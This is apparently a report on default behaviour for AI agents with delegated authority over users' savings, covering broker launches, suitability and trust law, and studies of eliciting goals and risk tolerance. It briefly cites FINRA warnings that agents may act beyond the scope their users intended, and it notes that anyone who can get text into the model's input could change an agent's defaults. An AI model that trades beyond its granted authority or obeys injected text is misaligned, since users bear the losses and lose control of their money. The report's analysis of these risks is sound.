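# Low-variance defaults for AI agents that manage users' money

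## What users hand over when an AI agent manages their money

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions, such as placing orders or making payments, as well as to answer questions. In 2026, several brokers and a large crypto exchange began letting customers connect agents to accounts that hold real money. A customer who connects an agent gives it delegated authority, meaning permission to act on the customer's money.

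Savers have long delegated decisions to stockbrokers, trustees and pension funds, and for the past fifteen years or so to robo-advisers, regulated services that use software to build and manage a portfolio based on a questionnaire. A robo-adviser has little to interpret, because it uses the customer's answers to assign a preset mix of funds, which it rebalances from time to time. An AI agent has to interpret instructions written in free text. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to reduce exposure if volatility rises dramatically. The agent has to decide what counts as dramatic, what to sell and how much, and then it places the orders. The same article reports a warning from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, about agents that act beyond what their users intended.

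In this report, a mandate is the record of a delegation's purpose, permitted actions, limits and duration. Discretion is the power to decide on a transaction without asking the user each time. The default is whatever the agent holds and does when the user has not specified otherwise, and a deviation is any holding or action outside the default.

Ana, who is 35, has $40,000 in a current account and $20,000 in her employer's shares. She tells an agent only to "look after my savings". This mandate gives the agent a rough purpose but doesn't specify permitted actions, limits or duration.

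### Four levels of authority

How much Ana's vagueness matters depends on what the agent is allowed to do. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) separates four levels of autonomy: assist (by informing the user), recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously.

| Level | Han's example from wealth management | What it could mean for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Surface information | The agent points out that a third of her savings is in one company |
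| Recommending | Recommend an allocation | It suggests selling half the shares and buying a broad fund |
| Acting with approval | Execute an approved rebalance | It prepares both orders and waits for her to confirm |
| Acting alone | Rebalance autonomously | It sells, buys, and notifies her afterwards |

The same model can be used in all four rows. In Han's credit example, an agent that summarises a loan applicant's file leaves the decision to a human reviewer, but if the same agent can refuse the loan, the lender has to explain and defend the refusal. For Ana, the biggest change is between the third row and the fourth. If she has to confirm each order, a bad default leads to a bad suggestion that she can decline if she reads it, whereas if the agent acts alone, the order is placed before she sees it and she bears the result.

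An agent can act alone without having much discretion. Ana has left every decision to her agent, but a user who tells an agent to buy $100 of a named fund on the first of each month leaves it almost nothing to decide. Banks have offered standing orders like that for decades.

### What is on sale

Robinhood, a US retail broker, opened its platform to AI agents on 27 May 2026. It has about 27 million funded customers, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026). Customers supply their own agent, which can be Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or another, and connect it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications use outside services. They then open a separate "agentic" account and move money into it. Robinhood (2026) promised in its launch announcement a notification for every trade, a live feed of activity and a button that disconnects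 the agent at once.

According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a connected agent can view accounts and prices, simulate an order to see any warnings, and place or cancel orders. At first, agents could place only long orders in shares, so they could not bet on a price falling. Finder, a comparison site, reports that the service has since added options and crypto.

According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can trade only in the separate agentic account but can read all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances, positions and order history. Ana could therefore limit how much money the agent can trade by choosing how much to move into that account, but she could not keep the rest of her Robinhood holdings private from the agent or from the company that runs the model.

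Approvals at launch were weaker than a quick reading of the announcement would suggest. The opt-in manual approvals covered purchases on a companion product, a virtual credit card for agents with a customer-set spending limit. For trades, Robinhood said that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", but a customer could tell the agent to stop asking and let it trade without confirmation. The check on a trade therefore depended on the agent's own instructions, which made it weaker than an account limit, which the broker enforces and the model cannot change.

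Robinhood states that customers assume all risk for the orders outside agents place, up to the loss of the entire investment. It says that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents and that they can misinterpret instructions. It also treats every investment decision an agent makes as the customer's own. That reasonably describes someone who asked for $200 of a particular share, but it fits Ana badly because she has made no investment decision.

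On 29 September Robinhood announced its own agents, which run inside its app on models from OpenAI and other laboratories. Robinhood (2026) set manual approval of each trade to "on" by default, but the customer can switch it off at any time. Finder describes trade approvals for outside agents as still rolling out. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of the broker's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, while the company's announcement promised the service "soon" to eligible US customers. Roberts also wrote that agents were transacting nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood used that figure for all uses of its tools, including price lookups. A firmer measure of scale is the number of customers who had opened agentic accounts since May, which was more than 150,000, or about half of one per cent of the customer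 base.

According to Roberts, Robinhood holds that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that a customer who acts on an agent's suggestion is in much the same position as one who asked the internet or a friend. This matters because advice usually brings a duty of suitability, the legal requirement that a recommendation fit the client's goals, finances and willingness to take risk. Roberts adds that it is unclear who would be liable if an agent's trading went wrong.

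Other firms have drawn the lines in different places:

- Coinbase, the crypto exchange, launched Coinbase for Agents in June 2026. The customer can confine the agent to an isolated portfolio or let it use the main account. At launch, caps on trade size and spending were still to come.
- Scalable Capital (2026), a German bank, opened its platform to AI assistants on 25 August. Clients approve trades and savings plans before execution, and can make deposits and withdrawals only through the bank's own website and app. Scalable Capital's *agentic investing* page offers a choice of read-only, restricted or full access.
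- Charles Schwab began a small pilot in October that connects traders' AI models to its systems but bars them from moving client funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026).

The control users hand over can change quickly, as it did at Interactive Brokers. In August 2026, the broker's service was a clear case of acting with approval, because the AI drafted an instruction and the client submitted the order. Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* promised that "Instructions never become orders automatically." On 3 December, *Interactive Brokers Adds AI Search and Earnings Summaries* (Chen, 2026) reported that eligible clients could now authorise agents to trade shares and options worldwide without confirming each order. This report warrants some caution because it is a brief item on a trade-news site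 and seems at odds with the broker's August promise.

All these firms have had to decide who approves a trade, but their launch material contains little guidance on what an agent should buy for a customer with no strategy. Robinhood's sample requests include a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain and a rule for buying a share whenever it drops 2% in a day. Coinbase suggests having the agent watch a customer's cash around the clock so that idle funds are "always working". Ana's $40,000 is idle by that standard, but it may also be the money she would live on if she lost her job.

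### How people use AI for money now

The best data on ordinary behaviour were collected just before these launches. In *From Information to Delegation*, Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million prompts that 6,304 people typed into ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025. Of these people, 2,499 lived in the United States and 3,805 in India. All were paid volunteers, and most were young, with 58% of the US group and 89% of the Indian group between 18 and 34. The researchers split the chat histories into single-topic conversations and trained a classifier to find the ones about money. From these they picked out the conversations that mentioned a financial product or service, and trained a second classifier to label what the user wanted.

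Half of the American users and 44% of the Indian users had at least one conversation about financial services. Bilal and colleagues sorted the labels into three levels of authority. "Inform" roughly corresponds to informing, "shape" roughly corresponds to recommending, and "act" covers acting with or without approval. One conversation can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

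| Level | Share of US financial conversations | Share of Indian financial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Shape | 58.6% | 49.7% |
| Act | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Even the small share of "act" conversations overstates how much people delegated. The study separates instructions with defined terms, such as a transfer of £500 to a named person, from requests that leave part of the decision to the AI, such as investing the user's money "in the best option". Nearly all the "act" conversations gave defined instructions, and requests that handed over a decision rounded to 0.0% in both countries. Ana's request is of the second kind, so a designer who wants to know what people usually mean by such words has almost no real examples to study.

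The exact figures deserve little weight. Real cases were so scarce that the researchers wrote synthetic ones to train the second classifier, and these made up 96% of its examples of delegated decisions. Its overall accuracy was moderate, with an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of about 71 out of 100. The rough size of the result is more reliable, because the researchers also found that requests for action made up less than 1% of conversations when they assembled the data.

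The study's date is a bigger limitation. In autumn 2025 a chatbot had no official route into a Robinhood account, so the low figure reflects what the tools could do as well as what people wanted from them. The "shape" figures may be a better guide to what comes next. In the study, 22.6% of American users and 19.3% of Indian users asked for help choosing the best product or strategy, most often about investments. These people already take recommendations from a language model, so a broker that adds a "confirm" button would move them up a level with little change in their habits.

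### Return, variance and what "low variance" leaves out

The return on a holding is its gain or loss over a period, including any income, as a share of its starting value. A fund that will either gain 25% or lose 15% over the next year, with equal chances, has an average, or expected, return of 5%. Variance measures how widely returns spread around that average, and is calculated as the average of their squared distances from it. Both outcomes here lie 20 percentage points from the average, so the variance is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. Volatility is the square root of variance, which converts it back to a percentage, here 20%. A deposit that pays 5% with certainty has the same expected return and no variance.

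Diversification means spreading money over holdings that do not all rise and fall together. Suppose a portfolio holds n shares in equal amounts, each with volatility s, and each pair with correlation r (a number that is 1 when two shares move in lockstep and 0 when their movements are unrelated). Then:

portfolio variance = s²/n + (1 − 1/n) × r × s²

If each share has a volatility of 40% and the correlation between any two is 0.3, a portfolio split equally among twenty shares has a volatility of about 23%, and one split among a hundred about 22%. Adding shares shrinks the risk specific to each one towards zero, but doesn't remove the risk they have in common. If all the shares have the same expected return, spreading the money across them doesn't lower that return, so diversification is unusually cheap protection.

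Passive investing applies the idea to a whole market. The investor holds a broad market at low cost and does not try to pick winners. A passive fund can still lose a lot of money, though people sometimes treat "passive" as a synonym for "safe". The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost more than half its value between October 2007 and March 2009, and a passive fund that tracked it lost about as much.

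How much of this a person should bear depends on both their risk tolerance, which is how much risk they are willing to take, and their risk capacity, which is how much loss their finances can absorb. The two are easy to confuse, and an agent can't determine either from Ana's four words. She might enjoy a gamble while supporting two children on an insecure salary, or she might hate every dip but have thirty years and a generous pension ahead of her.

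A low-variance default is one that keeps the spread of outcomes for the user small, measured against a stated goal and time horizon. Without the goal and the horizon the phrase has no definite meaning, and cash is the easiest way to see why. Suppose Ana's current account pays no interest. In a month her $40,000 will still be $40,000 and will buy almost exactly what it buys today. In 30 years it will still be $40,000, but what it buys will depend on inflation:

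| Average inflation over 30 years | What $40,000 would buy, in today's money |
|---|---|
| 2% | about $22,100 |
| 3% | about $16,500 |
| 4% | about $12,300 |

The money shrinks in every row, but variance does not measure that shrinkage, because a loss that is certain has zero variance. How much the money shrinks is uncertain, and variance does measure that uncertainty, but only when one calculates it in purchasing power over decades.

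A government bond that pays a single inflation-adjusted sum in 30 years has the opposite profile. Unless the government defaults, the holder knows today how much the payment will buy. But the bond's price would fall by about a quarter if interest rates after inflation rose by one percentage point next week. The bond would therefore be a much riskier choice than cash for the house deposit Ana needs next spring, but the reverse is closer to true for her retirement.

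### What the agent faces with Ana

Doing nothing would not keep Ana's risk low either. If her employer's shares have a volatility of 40%, which is plausible for a single company, a typical swing over a year is about $8,000, or 13% of everything she has told the agent about. The same company pays her salary, so she could lose part of her savings and her job in the same year. Selling the shares would narrow the range of outcomes, but it might also bring a tax bill, break her employer's rules on when staff may sell, or get rid of something she meant to keep. The agent also can't be sure that by "savings" she meant the shares as well as the cash.

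A human adviser would ask Ana, and an agent can too. But the agent may already have access to her account while it waits for an answer, and she may answer vaguely or not at all. So a designer has to decide what the agent should do until it knows more, and who may change that default: Ana alone, the company that runs the product, the agent itself because of a passing remark in a chat, or anyone who can get text into the model's input.

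## What the law requires when a client's wishes are unclear

The law treats human advisers and trustees differently when a client's wishes are as unclear as Ana's. A firm that advises clients or manages their portfolios must find out about each client, and if it can't, it generally must not recommend anything. A trustee, who already holds money for someone else, must invest it prudently even when nobody has left detailed wishes. Neither rule clearly covers an AI agent that a customer has connected to her own brokerage account.

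### Advisers and brokers in the United States

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser is a fiduciary, which means it must put the client's interests ahead of its own. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, explained the duty in a 2019 interpretation. An adviser to a retail client must make a reasonable inquiry into the client's finances, experience and goals, and must reasonably believe that its advice is in the client's best interest. The adviser and client can agree to narrow the service, for example to a single account, but the client can't waive the duty altogether.

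According to an SEC staff bulletin, an adviser's duty covers the whole relationship with the client, but a broker's covers only recommendations. Regulation Best Interest, which took effect in 2020, applies to a broker "when making a recommendation" to a retail customer (eCFR, *Regulation best interest*).

When a broker recommends something, it needs a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in that particular customer's best interest, given the risks, rewards and costs and what the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) calls the customer's "investment profile". The profile includes age, other investments, finances, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, liquidity needs (how much cash the customer may need, and how soon) and risk tolerance. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said that a broker that knows too little to form a reasonable belief breaks the rule if it makes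 the recommendation anyway.

A broker can have the duty even when it says nothing. If it has agreed to monitor an account, the SEC treats its silence as an implicit recommendation to hold. A broker that had agreed to monitor Ana's $20,000 of employer shares would therefore need a reasonable basis for leaving them alone.

FINRA's Rule 2111 sets a similar, older suitability test. FINRA explains that the rule no longer covers recommendations that fall under Regulation Best Interest, so it now matters mainly for other customers, such as institutions. FINRA's Rule 2090, "Know Your Customer", applies to every account, whether or not the broker recommends anything. It requires the broker to use reasonable diligence to learn the essential facts about the customer and about the authority of each person acting for the customer. Software is not a "person" in law, so it is uncertain how the rule applies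 to a program that Ana has authorised to trade.

### What a robo-adviser would have to ask Ana

A US robo-adviser is a registered investment adviser, so it owes the full fiduciary duty even if its only contact with the client is a web form. The SEC (2017) issued staff guidance on how such firms could meet their obligations. Its staff had found that questionnaires varied in length and content. According to COMPLY's *SEC Issues Regulatory Compliance Guidance for Online Robo Advisers*, the staff suggested that firms consider whether their questions gather enough information to support suitable advice, whether clients can understand the questions, and how to handle conflicting answers. For example, a pop-up box could alert the client to the conflict, or the system could flag it for an employee to follow up.

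The guidance prescribes no list of questions. The items in a broker's investment profile are a reasonable guide, though, and Ana's four words leave most of them blank:

| Fact about the client | What the agent knows | What a robo-adviser might need to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 35 | Nothing more |
| Other investments | $20,000 in her employer's shares | Does she have a pension, a home or other accounts? |
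| Finances | $40,000 in a current account | What are her income, debts and dependants, and how secure is her job? |
| Tax status | Nothing | What is her tax rate, and what did she pay for the shares? |
| Objectives and time horizon | "Look after my savings" | What is the money for, and when will she spend it? |
| Liquidity needs | Nothing | How much might she need at short notice? |
| Experience | Nothing | Has she held investments through a fall in the market? |
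| Risk tolerance | Nothing | How large a loss would she accept? |

Suppose Ana chooses the highest risk setting and then says she needs the $40,000 for a house deposit next spring. If the software averaged her answers into a "moderate" score, it would hide the conflict and put the deposit at risk. Under the staff's approach, the firm would point out the conflict and resolve it before investing the money.

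### The European rule against recommending without information

The EU's main investment law, MiFID II, requires more explicit questions. Under Article 25(2), a firm that gives investment advice or manages portfolios must obtain the necessary information about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including the ability to bear losses, or risk capacity) and objectives (including risk tolerance).

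Article 54(8) of a supporting regulation prohibits a firm from making a recommendation if it doesn't get the information. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) compares this rule with Swiss law, which requires a provider that can't assess suitability to tell the client so before providing the service. The same gap in Ana's answers would therefore stop a recommendation in Germany but lead to a warning in Switzerland.

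Kurz and colleagues also ran a simulation that shows why the missing facts matter. They wrote mandates for four imaginary clients, turned these into eight decisions, and had software choose the best portfolio and level of service for each. When they left out what the clients owed, the software followed its instructions but still breached the clients' liquidity requirements twice. The sample is far too small and artificial to give an error rate. But the same problem would apply to Ana, whose agent could optimise her savings perfectly and still tie up the money she needs for next month's rent.

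The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, says in its suitability guidelines that firms should not rely too heavily on clients' own assessments of their knowledge or finances. Asking which products a client has owned is better than asking whether she feels experienced. Automated services need controls that catch contradictory answers, and firms should document and test their algorithms. The amount of information a firm needs depends on the service, so it would need more to manage all of Ana's savings than to recommend one simple product. Under Article 54(1), a firm that automates the suitability assessment remains fully responsible for it.

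### Britain's middle course

After Brexit, the UK kept the EU's suitability test for most investment business. For some other business, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has a blunter rule that a firm without the necessary information must not make a personal recommendation or decide to trade for the client. The restriction on trading matters for AI agents because it rules out acting on a guess as well as advising on one.

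Many people with modest savings never get a suitability assessment because personal advice costs too much. The FCA introduced targeted support for them, publishing final rules in December 2025 with a start date of 6 April 2026. An authorised firm defines a group of consumers who share certain circumstances and prepares a suggestion for that group. It can then offer the suggestion to a customer who fits the group without assessing everything about her. The firm must have reasonable grounds to expect that the suggestion will leave people in the group better off, and must make clear that it is not individual advice.

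If Ana lived in Britain, a firm might define a group of employed people who hold more than six months' spending in cash, have no expensive debts and don't plan to use the money for at least five years. It might suggest moving part of the cash into a diversified fund. The firm would still have to ask Ana about her spending, debts and plans to know whether she belonged in the group.

Targeted support is close to what a designer of defaults needs, since it lets a firm that knows little about a client suggest what is probably right for similar people. But it covers only suggestions, so the client would still have to decide, and the firm would need a different permission to trade at its own discretion. Pension law goes further and lets schemes invest for members who never choose.

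### How trust law handles silence

A trustee can't deal with uncertainty by declining to advise, because the trustee already controls the assets on behalf of the beneficiary. In the United States, the Uniform Prudent Investor Act sets out the trustee's investment duties. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, approved it in 1994, and nearly every state has since enacted some version.

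Earlier law often judged each investment on its own, and some states kept lists of assets that trustees could buy. The Act applies its standard to the portfolio as a whole. Section 2 requires an overall strategy with risk and return objectives "reasonably suited to the trust". The Act doesn't prohibit any kind of investment outright, so a volatile share can be a prudent small holding in a broad portfolio. Holding only cash can be imprudent if the beneficiary won't need the money for 30 years.

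The trustee must consider inflation, tax, the beneficiary's other resources, any special value an asset has to the beneficiary, and needs for liquidity, income and growth. The trustee must also make a reasonable effort to verify the relevant facts, so the Act does not allow guessing when the beneficiary is easy to reach.

Section 3 requires a trustee to diversify the investments unless special circumstances mean that the trust's purposes are better served without diversifying. Such circumstances might include a large tax bill on selling or a family's wish to keep control of its business. Under section 4, a new trustee has a reasonable time to review the assets and decide what to keep. A trustee who leaves an inherited portfolio unchanged may therefore have to defend that decision.

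Doing nothing can be expensive, as *In re Estate of Janes* shows. Rodney Janes died in 1973 with 71% of his share portfolio in Eastman Kodak. The bank that administered his estate kept most of the Kodak shares for years while their price fell by more than half. In 1997, New York's highest court upheld an award of about $4 million against the bank. The court applied an older standard of prudence than the Act's, but still found that the bank should have dealt with the concentration.

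A trustee who took over Ana's $60,000 would first find out about her job, debts and plans, and would keep enough cash for likely needs. The trustee would review her shares in her employer early, though tax or the employer's dealing rules might justify selling them in stages. The trustee would put the rest into diversified holdings, but the Act gives no formula for dividing it between shares and bonds. The official commentary notes only that a trust for an elderly widow of modest means can tolerate less risk than one for a young heir to a fortune.

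The comparison with a trustee has limits. Ana owns her money, and she can answer questions about it. A trust document sets out the trust's purpose and usually gives the trustee the power to sell, while an instruction to "look after my savings" may not authorise selling anything. A trustee is also a person or company that the beneficiary can sue.

Even so, trust law suits an agent that already controls an account better than the rule against recommending does. That rule works well when a client's money is in an insured bank account, because an adviser who refuses to advise leaves her about as safe as she was, but refusing to advise Ana about her shares leaves her with most of her risk. An agent could, however, use trust law's prudent investor standard to justify a confident mistake, such as putting her house deposit into a bond fund a month before she needs it. A sensibly designed agent would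 ask the client first, as both bodies of law require, and use the prudent investor standard to decide what to do if she doesn't answer.

The Act's rules are defaults, because the person who creates a trust can expand, restrict or remove them in the trust document. A trustee who reasonably relies on that document's terms is not liable to the beneficiary for following them. A founder can therefore tell the trustee to keep the family company's shares, but without such an instruction, the duty to diversify applies.

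### Who owes the duties when software makes the decision

Only people and firms, not software, can owe these duties. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American common law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. An AI agent is therefore not an "agent" in the legal sense, and the question is which person or company behind it, if any, owes Ana these duties.

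A registered firm that uses AI to serve its own clients is clearly responsible for what it recommends. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a briefing from the US law firm Debevoise, warns that there is no "GenAI made me do it" defence. In the briefing's example, a generic prompt takes no account of the client's risk tolerance, liquidity needs or objectives. A broker that simply relied on the output would probably breach Regulation Best Interest, and an adviser would probably breach its duty of care. The firm must also be able to explain why a recommendation was better for the client than reasonably available alternatives, which is hard if nobody can reconstruct how the model chose it.

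FINRA's *2111. Suitability* explicitly bars a broker from disclaiming a suitability duty that it has. But if the duty arises only when the broker recommends something, a broker that only connects Ana's own agent and carries out its orders can argue that it never had one. Robinhood's terms take this approach, and Finder found that the terms of all four agentic trading platforms it compared leave responsibility with the customer.

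The argument depends on what counts as a recommendation. FINRA's predecessor gave examples in a 2001 notice on online brokers. A tool that lets customers search securities by their own criteria generally doesn't make a recommendation, but a tool that takes a customer's goal, age, finances and risk tolerance and then displays specific securities to buy or sell does.

Neither example covers an outside agent that Ana chose and connected, because the broker supplies none of the reasoning. The agents Robinhood now runs in its own app look much more like the second example. Like them, the portfolio tool in the notice responds to what the customer enters, so Robinhood could not easily set its agents apart by arguing that they only respond to a conversation the customer starts. Robinhood's position that hosting agents is not advice therefore looks considerably weaker for its own agents than for outside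 ones.

Even when the broker recommends nothing, it must still know its customer and seek the best reasonably available terms for her orders. Before it lets her trade options, it must look into her finances and objectives. But these duties wouldn't require the broker to check whether each of the agent's later orders fits Ana's goals.

The company that supplies the model might owe duties of its own. US law defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising on securities for compensation, and Debevoise notes that an agentic tool giving such advice could trigger the registration requirement. A tool built to place trades for other people could also make its operator a broker. A developer might respond that it sells a general-purpose assistant and is not in the business of investment advice. It might also invoke the exemption for publishers, which the Supreme Court applied to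 impersonal investment newsletters in 1985, but that exemption is a poor fit for an agent that reads Ana's balances and tells her to sell half her shares. If a court found that the developer was an adviser, the fiduciary duty would apply even if the company had never registered.

SEC staff have taken a related position on crypto. According to Alston & Bird's *When Is a Crypto Interface a Broker?* (2026), a trading interface may avoid broker status if it has no discretion and leaves the user in control of the transaction, even if it charges a fee for each trade. An interface that steers users or structures their transactions is more likely to be a broker. The staff statement covers only crypto interfaces, but an agent that chose Ana's investments for her would fail the same test because it would be exercising discretion.

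### What regulators have said about AI agents

FINRA has been the most specific about AI agents. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, was its first to discuss their risks. The report's chapter *GenAI* warns that agents may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". The distinction between actual and intended authority matters for Ana because her agent may have technical permission to sell the employer's shares when she meant it to manage only the cash.

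*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post by Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, listed agents that devise trading strategies and execute trades among the types that brokers were beginning to explore. It also noted that general-purpose agents may lack the knowledge that complex financial tasks require. The post created no new legal requirements. FINRA holds that its existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology.

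*FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) covers the next annual report, published in December 2026, and reports that a quarter of FINRA's member firms now use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA repeated its warning about scope and added that agents can compound their own errors. Its suggested safeguards for firms include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. Yet some brokers that FINRA oversees are selling customers agent access to trading. The safeguards are suggestions to firms rather than rules for customers' own agents, but the contrast is hard to justify from Ana's point of view.

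SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in May that, in his personal view, firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" (Atkins, 2026, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). That covers a robo-adviser that builds a language model into its service. It is less clear who has "deployed" an agent when one company makes the model, another provides the account and a user connects the two.

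In June, Foster and Sherman (2026), two senior House Democrats on financial services, and five colleagues sent Atkins 13 questions about agentic trading. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes or removes any of the broker's obligations, when an agent's developer would have to register, and whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions or order sizes. Their deadline was 31 July. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) had found no public reply by 13 August. The lack of a public reply may mean little, since the letter came from the minority party and the SEC had no obligation to answer it publicly.

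The SEC's examiners are focusing on firms that clearly owe duties. Their fiscal 2027 priorities include checking whether a recommended product's volatility, liquidity, time horizon and costs fit the client's profile (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*).

In Europe, regulators have also relied on existing rules. ESMA told investment firms in May 2024 that their management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. In 2025 it warned retail investors against relying solely on public AI tools. The FCA says it plans no AI-specific rules and will use its existing ones, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. In January 2026 it opened a review of AI's long-term effects on retail finance, including agents that act for consumers. These positions are clear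 about authorised firms, but they don't specify who must check that an agent the customer supplies is suitable for her.

### What Ana's own agent has to ask

If Ana connects a general-purpose agent to a US brokerage account and gives it her four-word instruction, no rule clearly requires the agent to ask her anything before it trades. The broker will have collected some information when she opened the account, but it has no general duty to share that information with the agent or check the agent's orders against it.

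EU law would give Ana slightly more protection. For complex products, a broker that only executes orders must ask about her knowledge and experience, and warn her if the product seems inappropriate or she doesn't answer. It need not ask about her finances or goals. For ordinary listed shares and simple funds, it can also skip the questions about knowledge and experience if she initiates the order and the broker warns her that it has made no assessment. This exemption is meant for customers who decide to place the order themselves, and it is debatable whether Ana initiates a trade that her agent devised and she never saw.

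The same purchase can therefore have very different legal consequences. Suppose an agent puts $30,000 of Ana's cash into a fund that holds only semiconductor companies, and the fund falls by 40%. If a robo-adviser had done this based on four words, Ana would have a strong claim that it breached its duty. If her own connected agent did it, the broker would say it had recommended nothing, and the developer's legal status is unsettled. FINRA's *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities* advises users of automated trading to keep checking that the activity in their accounts fits their goals and risk tolerance. Ana delegated because she didn't want to do that, so her agent will ask her the questions in the robo-adviser's table only if its designer chooses to include them.

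## Asking the user, and how far to trust the answer

People who ask an AI about money often leave out facts it would need to invest for them. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 US adults write prompts describing their finances and asking for advice on spending and investing. The researchers told them to include anything that might help and to assume that the model knew nothing about them. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% of people gave an amount in dollars. When they asked for investment advice, 40% mentioned their attitude to risk, but across all three prompts only 6% mentioned needing ready cash. These figures come from a keyword search, which will miss some phrasings, but they are low enough that an agent relying on Ana to volunteer the important facts will probably not get them all.

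### What to ask

A question is worth asking if the answer could change what the agent does. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, turn this into a calculation. For each missing fact, they find the plan with the smallest worst-case loss, given that the fact could be true or false. That is the loss from not knowing. If one plan is best either way, this loss is zero and the agent has no reason to ask.

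Ana's favourite fund company would score close to zero. Five other things would not:

- What the money is for. Her answer may also settle whether "savings" includes the shares.
- When she will need it. No single holding is best both for next spring and for 30 years from now.
- What she has for emergencies. If the $40,000 is her only reserve, part of it has to stay in cash however bold she feels.
- What she owes. Repaying a $10,000 credit card debt at 22% interest saves about $2,200 a year with certainty, and no low-risk investment pays that.
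- Her risk capacity and her risk tolerance. The agent can estimate the first from her other answers, but only she can state the second.

A designer can't count on the model to find such questions. Tang and colleagues built 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans and assigning nurses, and hid some facts from four models. They paired facts that changed the best plan with similar-sounding facts that didn't. Before submitting a first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions had learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. On one set of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol learned only 37% of the facts that mattered, even though it asked about 11 questions per task. These tasks had nothing to do with savings, and the simulated user answered only specific questions, so the percentages won't carry over. Still, the results are a good reason to build the essential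 questions into the product rather than leave them to the model's judgement.

Real users are also less helpful than the simulated ones that developers often test with. When an agent proposed a wrong plan to the 19 people in the same study, 43% of their replies rejected it without giving the fact needed to fix it. An ordinary simulated user did this 7% of the time. Ana may say "no, not that" and leave her agent to work out why.

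An agent can still learn a good deal about a user through conversation. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory study in which 64 people played investors with scripted circumstances. The AI advisers often matched human advisers at working out what the investor wanted, but they struggled when those wants conflicted. An adviser that misunderstood a client did little good or steered the client towards unsuitable assets. Participants were poor judges of this, and were more satisfied with an extroverted adviser even though its advice was worse. A designer could therefore learn little from a high satisfaction score about whether the questions had worked.

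### Why one risk question is a poor instrument

Ana can look up or at least estimate her goals, dates and debts. Her willingness to bear a loss is harder to determine, and a single multiple-choice question is a common way to measure it. The US Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, for example, offers four statements, from taking substantial risks for substantial returns to taking no financial risk.

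The same households answered this survey question in 2007 and 2009. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41% of the 3,712 people who answered both times chose a different statement the second time. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47, where 1 would mean that the first answer predicted the second perfectly.

The 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews, so some people had good reason to change their minds. But the average answer barely moved, which suggests that the crisis didn't simply push everyone in one direction. The researchers also used a Swiss and German study in which 171 people rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10 twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. Over a third changed their rating by two points or more, and the correlation between the two ratings was 0.57.

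Psychologists often look for a test–retest correlation of about 0.8, according to *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, though usually over one or two weeks. A fairer comparison comes from *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, in which Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents and separated random error from lasting change. They estimated a reliability of about 0.61 for questions about people's attitudes to risk, but only 0.25 for tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Replacing the question with such a task would therefore probably make the result less reliable. Measures with several items were considerably more reliable than single questions. Different measures also agreed poorly with one another, with an average correlation of 0.17, so "risk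 tolerance" may not be one thing that a better question could capture.

People's answers about risk can mislead partly because they aren't always thinking about money. Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020), in *How people know their risk preference*, asked more than 3,000 people in Germany how willing they were to take risks in general, and then asked them to explain their answers. People mostly recalled things they had done, so their answers had a basis in experience, but they mentioned relationships and traffic nearly as often as investments. A question about losing money should avoid some of this confusion.

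Arslan and colleagues also had outsiders read the explanations and guess each person's rating. The guesses correlated only 0.27 with the real ratings. An agent that guessed Ana's risk tolerance from a few anecdotes, without asking her, would be relying on weak evidence.

### How far the answer drives the advice

A noisy answer would do little damage if advisers treated it as one clue among many. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether language models do this. They generated 1,000 synthetic clients whose age, income, savings, debts and other traits varied almost independently. Four OpenAI models built a portfolio for each client from a list of 20 products, ranging from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. Ross and Lo fitted simple statistical models that predicted the allocations from the clients' traits, and measured how much each trait contributed to the predictions.

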